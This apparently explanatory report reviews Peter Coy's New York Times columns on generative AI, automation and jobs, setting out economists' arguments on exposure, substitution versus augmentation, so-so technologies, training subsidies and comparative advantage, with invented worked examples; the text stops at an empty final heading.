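# Peter Coy's New York Times columns on generative AI, productivity and jobs

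## Who Peter Coy is and what he wrote about AI

Peter Coy is an American journalist who wrote an economics newsletter for the Opinion section of The New York Times from 2021 until February 2025. In the newsletters that dealt with artificial intelligence (AI), he repeatedly asked whether it would replace workers or help them, and who would decide. He mostly put these questions to economists, several of whom work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

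The question is largely about generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a little over a year after Coy joined the Times. Until then, worries about automation had centered on robots and blue-collar work. Because ChatGPT could write passable prose, the debate expanded to include office workers too.

The debate remains unsettled. A survey of it by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a camp that expects AI to substitute for human intellect across many fields and cause mass unemployment. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years, and doubts that new jobs will fully make up for the loss. The economist Anton Korinek expects that if developers reach artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can match people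 at all kinds of intellectual work, workers will not benefit in the end as they did from the Industrial Revolution. Coy leaned instead toward the view that people can still choose how AI affects work.

### Career and newsletter

Coy covered technology before he covered economics. He started as a reporter at the Waterbury Republican-American in Connecticut, joined the Associated Press in 1980 as an editor in Albany, worked as its correspondent in Rochester, and wrote business news in New York from 1985. In December 1989 he moved to BusinessWeek as telecommunications editor. He became technology editor in October 1992, later joined the economics staff, and was economics editor when he left the magazine, by then called Bloomberg Businessweek. He spent 32 years there, according to the New York Financial Writers' Association, on whose board he sat. The Times hired him in the summer of 2021, and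 his last newsletter was due on February 7, 2025, according to *Coy’s economics newsletter at NY Times to end next month* (Chris Roush, 2025).

Roush (2021), in *NY Times hiring of Coy is for newsletter project*, relayed a report that the Times hired Coy as part of a plan to launch a newsletter product. That August the paper announced a set of subscriber-only newsletters, including Coy's and others by the linguist John McWhorter and the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom. In the announcement, which Nieman Lab (2021) covered, the Times explained that people who receive newsletters are far more likely to pay and to stay. Because the newsletter was for subscribers only, most of what Coy wrote is behind a paywall, and much of it circulates second-hand, in foreign reprints and in notes by the universities he quoted. A Florida high school put his January 2025 column on AI on a summer reading list.

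For most of his last three years there, he published three newsletters a week, about 400 in all. AI was a recurring subject but never his main one. Kathleen Kingsbury, the head of Opinion, told her staff that his subjects ranged from Social Security to his necktie collection, and she listed AI with inflation, taxes, congestion pricing and insurance among the things readers wanted explained.

The columns are short, and those below that are available in full run under a thousand words. Coy typically began with something new, such as a book, a paper or a conference, talked to the economist behind it, and sometimes called a second person with a different perspective. The resulting columns present the views of the people he interviewed clearly, but they are less good at showing how many other economists disagree. Each is best read as a report of one or two positions in a given week.

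### The columns on AI and automation

These are the relevant columns whose date and subject other records confirm:

- January 24, 2022: *A new book argues that unions can embrace technology that eliminates jobs* (2022), on the MIT economist David Autor.
- February 2023: *We’re Unprepared for the A.I. Gold Rush* (2023), with subject tags for regulation, OpenAI and Microsoft.
- January 24, 2024: a column on MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, a research program on technology and job quality.
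- March 22, 2024: "Will A.I. Take All Our Jobs? This Economist Suggests Maybe Not," with interviews of Autor, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo.
- April 5, 2024: a column on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a world in which AI does everything better than people.
- January 13, 2025: *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Us or Empower Us?* (2025), from the economists' annual meeting in San Francisco.

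The March date comes from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's listing of the column. The January 2024 column was probably headlined "AI should be a tool, not a curse, for the future of work," since Community Jameel, a philanthropic organization with ties to MIT, used those words as the title of its notice about the column. The column came out two days after the initiative's official launch, but the remarks in it date from a kick-off meeting the month before.

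The list is surely incomplete. Almost a year separates the February 2023 column from the next one, and during that year economists published the first experiments on ChatGPT and productivity. Coy may well have written about them, but the confirmed columns don't show that he did, so this report neither credits him with covering those studies nor faults him for missing them.

### Before ChatGPT: David Autor and *The Work of the Future*

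The column of January 2022 shows where Coy started. Its occasion was a book that MIT Press was about to release, *The Work of the Future: Building Better Jobs in an Age of Intelligent Machines*, by Autor, the historian of engineering David Mindell and Elisabeth Reynolds, who was then advising the president on manufacturing. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted the column in English as *Will Robots Really Destroy the Future of Work?*

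Coy opened with a joke that some people on the right love robots and hate unions, some on the left hate robots and love unions, and Autor loves both. Autor holds that automation will destroy some jobs, but will also make the workers who keep theirs more productive, raise incomes overall and create new kinds of work. Automation doesn't determine who receives the extra income or whether the new jobs are good, so he also supports unions, which can keep the gains from going only to the wealthy.

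Coy described what Autor did before becoming an economist. Autor dropped out of Columbia, worked as an administrative assistant in a Boston hospital, studied psychology at Tufts, drove across the country in a $250 Dodge Colt and taught computer skills to young people at a San Francisco church before taking a doctorate at Harvard. This history suggests why an economist might care about the quality of jobs as well as their number, though it isn't evidence about automation.

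Autor was unapologetic about technology, saying we need it and cannot avoid it. He worried about the economic system in which it is used. "Most people's fear of technology is really a fear of capitalism," he told Coy, meaning a fear of what markets will do with the machines.

He then distinguished a shortage of jobs from a shortage of *good* jobs, two complaints that people often confuse. Work on the book began when the pandemic recession had left millions unemployed. By the time it came out, the problem had changed, and Autor told Coy that the country had enough jobs overall but too few good ones. Some economists expected this shortage to correct itself, because millions of people were quitting and employers would have to offer better pay and conditions to replace them. Autor did not think that would be enough, because the market had failed to fix the problem in four decades.

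Coy supported this with a list of what had weakened workers over those decades. In 1979 about one private-sector worker in five belonged to a union (21 percent), but by 2019 only 6 percent did. The federal minimum wage didn't keep up with inflation, states underfunded the community colleges that train workers, and trade with China eliminated manufacturing jobs. The list is plausible, but Coy did not try to estimate how much each item contributed, or how much automation did. That matters because, if trade did most of the damage, stronger unions would repair less of it than the column implies.

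In the book, Autor, Mindell and Reynolds call for a higher federal minimum wage and changes to labor law that make it easier for workers to bargain together. They also attack shareholder primacy, the doctrine that a company should serve its owners' interests, because it leads firms to get rid of workers once they cost more than they bring in. They assign some responsibility to engineers, whose designs can give workers more power or take it away. Coy's later columns on AI build on this last point and make the design of the machine the main issue.

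Coy pushed back a little, telling Autor that the conclusions seemed liberal for an engineering school. Autor answered that MIT's president, Rafael Reif, had challenged the authors to work out the consequences of the technologies MIT was producing and how to limit the hardship. Coy did not raise the more obvious economic objection that a higher minimum wage makes workers more expensive relative to machines, giving employers another reason to automate.

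The next day Coy called Steve Preston, the chief executive of Goodwill Industries International, a nonprofit whose affiliates run thrift shops and train people for jobs. Under George W. Bush, Preston had headed the Small Business Administration and then been housing secretary. Coy asked him about unions and the minimum wage, but Preston talked mostly about building a "bridge" between workers and employers and making workers aware of how they might advance. He added in an email that fair wages were critical, but that his own focus was on helping people toward better-paid work.

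The two men agreed that workers need training to use automation instead of losing their jobs to it, and Preston thought the country was investing too little in its people. But Preston wanted to move workers out of bad jobs, while Autor also wanted to improve the jobs. If a shop assistant takes a course and leaves for something better, the shop still needs an assistant, and the next one starts at the old wage unless so many people leave that the owner has to raise it. Autor had just told Coy he did not trust that market pressure. Somebody also has to pay for the training, a problem Coy came back to in 2025.

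### The terms, worked through a paralegal's week

Arguments about AI and jobs easily go wrong because a job is too large a unit to analyze. It consists of many tasks, and a machine may take over some, speed up others and not affect the rest. For example, a paralegal, an assistant who prepares legal work for lawyers, might work 40 hours a week. The hours in this example are invented.

| Task | Hours | Could generative AI do it or speed it up? |
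|---|---|---|
| Reading and summarizing documents | 12 | Yes |
| Drafting letters and routine filings | 8 | Yes |
| Looking up cases, checking citations | 6 | Yes |
| Talking to clients and witnesses | 6 | Mostly no |
| Submitting papers to courts, scheduling | 5 | Not a plain chatbot; an AI agent that can operate software, probably |
| Meeting with the lawyers | 3 | Mostly no |

*Exposure* is the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. A plain chatbot could help with 26 of the paralegal's 40 hours, so the job is 65 percent exposed. Measured by tasks instead of hours, exposure is three out of six, or 50 percent. An agent could also handle the court papers and scheduling, which raises the total to 31 hours, or about 78 percent. Different studies can therefore give the same paralegal quite different scores, and the score rises as AI systems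 improve even if nothing in the office has changed.

*Substitution* means using a machine to do a task in place of a worker. Suppose the law firm uses software to read and summarize the documents. The paralegal used to spend twelve hours reading them and now spends two hours checking the results, so the week's work takes 30 hours.

*Augmentation* means using a machine to make a worker better at a task or able to do new ones. In this case, the paralegal still reads the documents but can also use the software to compare a contract with thousands of earlier ones, which nobody had time to do before. Augmentation also includes a beginner using the software's suggestions to draft as well as a veteran.

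*Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. If the paralegal used to prepare four case files in 40 hours, and four files take 30 hours after the substitution, labor productivity has risen by a third. Augmentation could produce the same increase if the paralegal finished a third more work in the same 40 hours.

If the firm has four such paralegals and gets the software that reads documents, work that took 160 hours takes 120. The partners can dismiss one person and keep the same caseload, or keep all four and take on a third more cases. Labor productivity rises by a third either way, so we can't tell from the statistic which they chose. The choice depends largely on whether cheaper legal work brings in more clients, and otherwise on who has a say in the decision. Autor made that second point about unions before the debate over chatbots began.

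Exposure figures need the same care. The Jordan Times' *The promise and peril of generative AI*, a 2023 commentary, reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that AI could automate as many as 300 million full-time jobs, and a finding by OpenAI researchers that roughly 80 percent of American workers could see at least some of their tasks automated. The second figure counts a paralegal with four hours of automatable work a week the same as one with thirty, though only the latter has much reason to worry about losing the job.

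## The view that AI can be designed to help workers

In January 2022 Coy presented Autor's case for living with robots. In January 2024 and January 2025 Coy himself argued that people can steer AI to make workers better at their jobs instead of taking the jobs away.

### Hoes and rakes

Coy's January 2024 column opened with a survey of AI researchers, whose predicted date for machines outdoing people at everything had moved much earlier. He argued that things don't have to turn out that way. In a passage that appears in Community Jameel's *AI should be a tool, not a curse*, he wrote that gardeners don't claw the soil with their bare hands, and that AI could be the hoes and rakes of this century.

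A hoe purely augments a gardener's work, since it does nothing until the gardener picks it up. But a hoe can never learn to do the gardening itself, and people disagree about whether AI will keep needing people to work with it. Comparing AI to a hoe shows what Coy hoped would happen but gives little reason to expect it.

Coy turned to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative for reasons to think AI can be designed to help workers. Autor directs the initiative with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Autor said that most economists treat the forces that have weakened less-educated workers like weather, as something people must adapt to. He thinks those economists are wrong, because people choose the direction of technology just as they choose minimum wages and labor law. The three directors' first policy memo, written in the fall of 2023, called for AI tools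 that let less-skilled workers do tasks that require more expertise, and for new kinds of work at every skill level.

Acemoglu was blunter at the kick-off meeting. He said that nothing is "inexorable" and that in most cases "AI will do whatever we choose it to do," according to MIT News's summary of Coy's column. Dan Huttenlocher, who helps coordinate the initiative, thought that AI changes what it means to be human because it surpasses human reason, but he too wanted people to make it a "collaborator."

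### The argument from San Francisco

A year later Coy took three rides in driverless Waymo taxis while attending the economists' annual meeting. The rides were smooth, with New Age music and an empty driver's seat, and he found them haunting. If the whole economy went the same way, the unemployed might have to live on the charity of whoever owned the machines. The rest of the column explains why this need not happen. Laid out in steps, which Coy did not do, the argument runs roughly as follows:

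1. People choose the direction in which technology develops.
2. Building machines to imitate people is a poor direction to choose.
3. Some machines that replace workers barely raise productivity, so society gives up little by doing without them.
4. Workers need a great deal of training to benefit from AI.
5. Employers and workers, left to themselves, will pay for too little of it.
6. Governments should therefore provide the training or subsidize it.

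The point about imitation comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a computer by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson argues that this gave researchers a bad goal. When a machine can do what a worker does, the worker loses bargaining power, and income shifts to whoever owns the machine. The owners' wealth then buys them political influence, so the workers can't easily vote themselves a share. Brynjolfsson calls this state the Turing Trap, in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

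Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is the less valuable goal. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated all the work of ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and clay pots but no vaccines or jet engines, because we are richer than they were mostly through having things they lacked entirely. He makes the same point with bookstores. Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in them, but he changed how people find and buy books instead.

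At one session Coy heard Brynjolfsson ask why AI researchers should copy the human mind when Henry Ford didn't build a car that copied the human walk. It is a good line, but a machine can replace a worker without resembling one. Waymo's cars replace the taxi driver without putting a robot behind the wheel. The danger Brynjolfsson describes depends on whether the machine provides the service the worker was selling, however it does so.

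### A machine that saves one dollar

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call a machine that replaces workers while barely raising productivity a *so-so technology*. Coy's example was the supermarket self-checkout kiosk. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it can also make goods cheaper, so people buy more and employers need more workers for the remaining tasks. A so-so technology takes away many tasks but hardly lowers prices, so it creates little new demand for workers.

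Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shop fills large orders, each of which takes an hour at the checkout and an hour of stocking shelves, and that it pays workers $20 an hour. Leaving aside the cost of the goods and the owner's profit, customers pay $40 an order. They spend $4,000 a day in total, whatever the price. The shop can now replace the cashiers with a machine that does the checkout for $19 an order, or with a better one that does it for $5.

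| | Cashiers | $19 machine | $5 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an order | $40 | $39 | $25 |
| Orders a day | 100 | 103 | 160 |
| Hours of human work a day | 200 | 103 | 160 |

The $19 machine eliminates almost half the work in the shop and gives customers three more orders a day. The $5 machine eliminates the same task, but output rises by 60 percent and the shop needs more shelf stockers, so it loses only 40 hours of work. If the lower price persuaded customers to spend $5,000 a day instead of $4,000, they would buy 200 orders and no hours would be lost. With the $19 machine they would have to spend $7,800, which nobody would expect after a price cut of one dollar. (Some of the money spent on either machine pays the people who build and repair it, so the loss across the economy is smaller than the loss in the shop.)

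Either machine doubles the shop's labor productivity, from half an order to one order per hour of human work. The so-so machine looks excellent by that measure because labor productivity doesn't account for the machine's cost. Its weakness shows up in total factor productivity, the output growth that remains after counting growth in labor and capital.

This is a good argument against so-so machines, but it gives no reason to turn down the $5 machine. Fewer uses of AI will be so-so as it gets cheaper and more capable, and anyone who worries about the cashiers will then need another argument.

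### Nine dollars of training

Coy's other argument concerned training. He quoted Brynjolfsson's estimate that for every dollar a company spends on machine learning, it may need to spend nine on "intangible human capital." The figure comes from research on digital capital that Brynjolfsson published with three co-authors in 2020, before ChatGPT. It covers more than training. Brynjolfsson introduces it while discussing both how companies reinvent themselves around a new technology and how they retrain people, and much of the expense in such cases is working out who should do what.

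It is also unclear how well the ratio applies to software that takes instructions in plain English. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, studied more than 20 large companies experimenting with generative AI and found no consensus on what training workers needed. Some tools reduced the skill needed for a task, while others required at least as much expertise as before.

The case for public money doesn't depend on the number nine, though. If a course costs $9,000 and raises what a worker produces by $5,000 a year for four years (invented figures again), it is worth $20,000 and someone should pay for it. But if the worker leaves for a competitor after a year, the employer has spent $9,000 to gain $5,000. Workers could pay for the course themselves, since they keep the skill, but many have no savings and can't borrow against future wages. Brynjolfsson concludes that governments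 should provide the training directly or give companies an incentive to do so, and Coy repeats this approvingly.

I think this is the soundest part of the column, and economists made the same case for subsidizing training long before AI. But the subsidy works only if the skill keeps its value. If software can do the worker's new task two years later, the course in the example returns $10,000 instead of $20,000, and a government that pays for many such courses mostly delays workers' displacement.

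### Who does the choosing

Acemoglu says AI will do what "we" choose, but in practice employers do most of the choosing. Armstrong and Shah found that companies had wide discretion over how generative AI affected jobs, which supports Acemoglu against people who talk about AI as if its effects were beyond human control.

Employers have reasons to prefer replacing workers with machines. Brynjolfsson notes that labor is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and that using a machine for an existing task is easier than redesigning the business. American tax law also favors replacement. Suppose two companies each make a billion dollars in profit, but one has a thousand employees and the other has none. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but it collects payroll and income taxes only at the company with employees.

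*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) adds a less obvious reason. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the company depends on what they know. Suppose a company pays workers $60 to make a product that sells for $100, and those workers could earn only $40 in another job. A machine could make a slightly worse version for $50, and that version would sell for $95. The owners' profit would rise from $40 to $45, so they would buy the machine, even though it uses more resources to make a worse product. The example is mine, but the paper cites evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo that companies do target automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium.

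They also blame AI developers, who sell what employers want to buy and mostly see a machine that surpasses people at everything as their field's highest goal. They admit that they have assessed where the investment goes only informally, and that tools that help workers may be less profitable.

Records of how people use AI fit this account fairly well. Anthropic sorts samples of conversations with its AI model, Claude, into "automation," in which the user hands over a task with little further input, and "augmentation," in which the two work together. Automation in this sense is close to substitution but not identical, since someone who asks Claude to translate a letter might never have hired a translator. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives a nearly even split for people chatting with Claude, but where businesses had connected Claude to their own software, 77 percent of the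 records showed automation and 12 percent augmentation.

The trend since then is less clear. Augmentation made up 53 percent of chats in February 2026, up from 52 percent three months earlier, according to PPC Land. Anthropic (2026) also reported in March that automation had fallen sharply in the business data, but by then its coding agent made up a large share of those data, and the agent splits one job into many small requests that count as separate tasks. Meanwhile, people were moving from chat to agents, which work alone for long stretches. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that the median chat to produce a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session with the coding agent took one human prompt.

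These percentages also depend heavily on definitions. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), which uses Anthropic's data, puts augmentation at 78.7 percent because it includes "feedback loops," in which a person keeps asking for corrections. Anthropic counts those loops, which make up 32.5 percent of the interactions, as automation. Doing the same here would lower augmentation to about 46 percent.

Delegating a whole task to AI can slow a worker down. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that people who used AI to help with their work went 24.3 percent faster, while those who handed it entire tasks went 17.7 percent slower because they had to review and debug the results. Agents have improved greatly since then, so I would not put much weight on the slowdown now.

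### Can anyone tell in advance?

Steering AI toward augmentation requires a way to recognize it. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types: those that make workers better at their present tasks, make machines better at theirs, automate tasks, let less expert workers do what only experts could before, or create new tasks. They conclude that only the last type is sure to help workers. For example, an electric cable stripper makes electricians faster but may lower the price of their work, whereas fiber-optic cable gave them a new skill to learn and sell.

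Real tools rarely fit only one of these types. The three economists describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners that suggests how to remove a stain and checks that the job is done. They compare it with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use similar technology and differ in intention. They can't say whether employers will end up using the cleaners' assistant the way Amazon uses its app.

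The economist Joshua Gans found this view exasperating. He argued that governments can't sensibly promote tools that help workers if economists can't predict which tools will. He also saw a paradox in defining "pro-worker" technology as technology that both expands what workers can do and makes their expertise more valuable, since expertise gets part of its value from being scarce. Universal education also spread expertise and reduced the premium for being able to read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers.

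The schooling example seems strong to me, though it doesn't refute the 2026 paper, which calls such technologies ambiguous rather than harmful. Four years earlier, Brynjolfsson had conceded in a note to his essay that the distinction between complements and substitutes is clear in theory but trickier in practice. For that reason, he preferred broad training and tax incentives to rules about particular technologies.

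Interviews from 2026 suggest that the same AI tool can augment some workers and substitute for others, so the difficulty isn't only one of prediction. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, recounts that one of these companies decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now query the database themselves. The software augmented the executives while substituting for the analysts the company didn't hire, so inspecting it, before or after it was adopted, wouldn't settle which kind of technology it was. These are a vendor's interviews with its own customers, but the example doesn't depend on how common such cases are.

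Something similar is happening inside Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, and junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Employees also began doing new kinds of work, such as building tools to track the agents. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) points out that measures of which existing tasks people give to agents miss this new work, so they may make AI look more like a pure substitute for workers than it is.

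### The looms

"Empowering workers might seem utopian but it's the historical norm," Coy wrote, giving mechanized looms as an example of a technology that made people more powerful and effective. Looms are a poor example. Acemoglu and colleagues write that skilled handloom weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the 19th century, and that the mills mainly hired indentured children and unmarried women at low pay. Power loom operators produced far more cloth per hour, but they were usually not the former handloom weavers and did not earn the weavers' old wages.

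Coy has a better case over a longer period. Brynjolfsson points out that the median hourly wage has grown more than tenfold since 1820, and takes this as a sign that augmentation has mattered more than automation. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give more credit to new tasks. Railways, engineering and clerical work eventually raised British wages, and more than six in ten Americans in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. In both accounts, workers as a group ended up much better off.

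But the new work may not necessarily go to the people who lost the old. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of skilled factory and office work appeared in the United States alongside the jobs that machines were taking over. After 1980, automation kept removing factory and clerical jobs, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree. So empowerment may well be the norm across two centuries, but the gains that came later with the railways were no help to a weaver in 1820.

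### What the MIT economists would do

Acemoglu and colleagues make nine proposals. They want governments to steer AI in health care and education, build up their own AI expertise, fund research on tools that work well with people, and award prizes for the best ones. They would also tax labor and machinery more evenly, enforce antitrust law against the dominant AI companies, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and protect people whose work trains the systems that may replace them. They would loosen licensing rules, such as those that stop a nurse practitioner with good software from doing some of a doctor's work. The nine proposals do not include direct public training, the remedy in Coy's column.

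Gans called this a laundry list and complained that the proposals don't follow from any identified market failure. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up his critique and adds that technology's effects on jobs come from millions of business decisions, which no plan made in Washington can arrange neatly. I think Gans is too harsh about taxes, because the bias toward machinery is specific and a government could remove it without judging any particular tool. His criticism is stronger on licensing. Letting nurses do doctors' work is good for nurses and patients, but the three economists' own classification says that it spreads expertise instead of creating new tasks, and that its effect on workers as a whole is ambiguous.

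The government has the most power to carry out the plan for health care and education, because it is already the main customer in both fields. Public insurance pays 43 percent of American health spending, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. After Congress offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records in 2009, the share that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less than a decade. A government that managed this could probably give every nurse a good AI assistant. But hospitals could then hire either more nurses or fewer, and none of the nine proposals determines which.

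## How many jobs AI will take

A hospital with good AI assistants may hire more nurses or fewer, depending partly on how much of the work the machines can do and at what price. In the spring of 2024, Coy published two columns, two weeks apart, that suggest very different outcomes for the economy as a whole. In March he interviewed economists who expected people to keep a place in the labor market, and in April he wrote about Nick Bostrom's book, in which machines do everything.

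### The economist in the headline

The economist who "Suggests Maybe Not" in the headline of the March column is almost certainly Noah Smith, who writes an economics newsletter, rather than Autor, Acemoglu or Restrepo. Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) had started a heated argument about AI and jobs five days before the column came out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #57*, then quoted a Times article whose writer had asked Smith to respond to Autor, Acemoglu and Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI at work.

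Smith argues that people may still have well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better than they are at every task. He relies on comparative advantage, which means being good at a task relative to the other things one could be doing. In his example, a certain amount of computing power could provide either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor could provide $200 worth of care. The AI is five times better at medicine, but the two produce more in total if the doctor sees the patient. If the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200 between them. If the AI sees the patient instead, they produce $1,000 plus the little the doctor can contribute to engineering.

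The arithmetic is right that the doctor will still have a task, but that task may not pay a decent wage. If an hour of AI provides five times as much care as an hour of the doctor's time, a clinic won't pay the doctor more than a fifth of what the AI costs. The doctor can charge at most $200 an hour when the AI costs $1,000 an hour, and only $2 when it costs $10. The doctor could switch to work in which the AI's lead is smaller, but a similar limit applies there. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general objection that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

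Smith answers that computing will stay expensive because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage. If the supply of computing grows faster than its valuable uses, the price falls and the doctor's wage falls too.

He also concedes that comparative advantage didn't save the horse. Horses were relatively good at pulling things, but once cars appeared, the land and human effort that went into keeping horses had more profitable uses. People can live without computing power, but both they and AI need energy. Smith told the Times by email that a regulation limiting the share of energy that goes to data centers would be enough to protect human jobs. When he republished the post in 2026, he stressed that his argument works only if AI faces limits that people don't. Mowshowitz replied that governments would have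 to enforce such a limit worldwide and that it would make computing vastly more expensive. He would rather stop anyone from building such a powerful AI.

Restrepo seems to have accepted part of Smith's argument. According to readers' summaries of the column, he expects people to keep some work, but as a small part of an economy where AI does most of the production.

### Less than 10 percent

Acemoglu told Coy that AI and computer vision would affect less than 10 percent of jobs over the next ten years, and called that an upper bound, according to MIT News. The MIT News notice is undated, but its names and subject fit the March column. Coy described Acemoglu and Autor as "optimistic about a continuing role for people in the labor market." By October, Acemoglu estimated that AI would heavily affect only 5 percent of jobs in a decade, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's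 *AI Can Only Do 5% of Jobs* (2024).

These estimates are low because they count only the tasks that would be worth automating, which are far fewer than the tasks AI could do. The evidence comes largely from *Beyond AI Exposure* (January 2024), in which Maja Svanberg, Neil Thompson and colleagues studied computer vision, software that recognizes what is in an image. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024) presented the study as some reassurance for the near term. As Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* explains, a company will replace workers at a task if a machine can do it for less than their wages, and the machine's cost depends on how good it has to be and how widely the company can use it.

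Suppose a small dairy employs four cheesemakers at $50,000 a year, and each spends a tenth of the time checking rinds for mold. A camera system that did the checking would save $20,000 a year. If the system costs $100,000 a year to develop and run, the dairy will keep checking by eye. A company with forty such dairies would save $800,000, so it would buy the system even if installing it everywhere tripled the cost. (All these numbers are invented.)

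The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that computer vision could do at least one task in 36 percent of American jobs outside farming, but only 8 percent of jobs had a task worth automating. Losing one task rarely eliminates a job, and the tasks computer vision could do account for less than 2 percent of pay in total.

Acemoglu applied this result to AI in general. In a talk reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he cited estimates that AI could do about 20 percent of the tasks in American jobs and that about 23 percent of computer vision tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 percent, which is presumably where the 5 percent comes from.

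The second figure is the weak one. Someone has to adapt a camera system to cheese rinds before it can inspect them, but an AI company can train one language model and sell it to millions of customers, who give it instructions in plain English. The costs that ruled out three-quarters of the vision tasks may therefore rule out a far smaller share of reading and writing tasks. If AI could do 40 percent of tasks and half of those were worth automating, the estimate would be 20 percent, more than four times as high.

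### Expert work for more people

Autor (2024) is more concerned with which jobs people will have than with how many. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, he dismisses the fear of mass unemployment on demographic grounds. Everyone who will turn thirty in 2053 has already been born, and birth rates have plummeted, so rich countries will run out of workers before they run out of jobs. This argument only covers the supply of workers, so it can't reassure anyone who expects employers to need fewer workers because machines will do the work.

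His argument about expertise is more original. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Controllers need years of training, while almost anyone can become a crossing guard.

In Autor's account, computers eliminated so many factory and clerical jobs because of the kind of expertise those jobs required. Machinists, typists and bookkeepers were paid to follow complicated rules accurately, and computers did that more cheaply. Computers made doctors and lawyers more productive, because their professions depend on judgment. Many people who would once have become clerks or factory workers went into cleaning, security and food service instead, and the competition kept wages there low.

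Autor thinks AI could reverse some of this because it learns from examples and can help with judgment as well as rules. A health worker with some medical training might use it to make decisions that only doctors make now, and something similar could happen in law, software and teaching. The workers would still need training. Autor compares AI to a nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous in the hands of a hobbyist. He calls this an argument about what is possible, "not a forecast."

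Acemoglu shares the hope but doubts that companies will build such tools without a push from government. Tawil, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's survey of the debate, places Autor among "the excited" and Acemoglu among "the patient."

Autor assumed that a person would still have to make the decision, and he expected AI mainly to advise, coach and alert that person. If AI can make the decision alone, the clinic needs neither the doctor nor the health worker to make it, so that part of the doctor's work no longer passes to the health worker.

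### Machines that do everything

Coy opened his January 2024 column with *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060.

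The researchers were much more cautious when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations, giving a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. This is strange because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that is better at all the tasks should be better at the job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, since both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do. Both also excluded cases in which being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury.

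Grace and colleagues did not know why the two questions got such different answers, but they pointed to two differences in the questionnaire. The question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people how much those jobs involve. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The survey is good evidence that many experts take full automation seriously, but poor evidence about when to expect it, because a change of wording moved the date by 69 years.

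In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build advanced AI safely, govern it well and share in enormous wealth, so that human labor becomes obsolete. He doesn't try to predict when this would happen, but asks what would then make life worth living. His earlier book, *Superintelligence*, was about how advanced AI could go wrong. In a review, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) calls the subject of *Deep Utopia* an "existentialist" threat rather than an existential one. Bostrom told Coda Story that people might still have a role as consumers. A theme park could automate all its staff, he said, but it would still need children to enjoy it.

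In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, the economist Robin Hanson thought it unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in control of such a world for long. That is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to live there, but it isn't a reason to expect people to keep their jobs.

In January 2025 Coy returned to the book. He wrote that, according to Bostrom, AI might one day be better than people at everything, including raising children, but that there was "no reason for humanity to race toward that dystopian outcome." He objects to the outcome and to rushing toward it, but he doesn't argue that full automation is impossible or explain what would slow it down. An AI company that holds back may lose its customers to one that doesn't, even if humanity as a whole has no reason to race.

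The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes Bostrom's scenario, in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. Acemoglu estimates that more than three-quarters of what AI could do would be too expensive to automate. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether cost, and the things people still do better, will keep limiting automation as AI improves.

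### What has happened to employment

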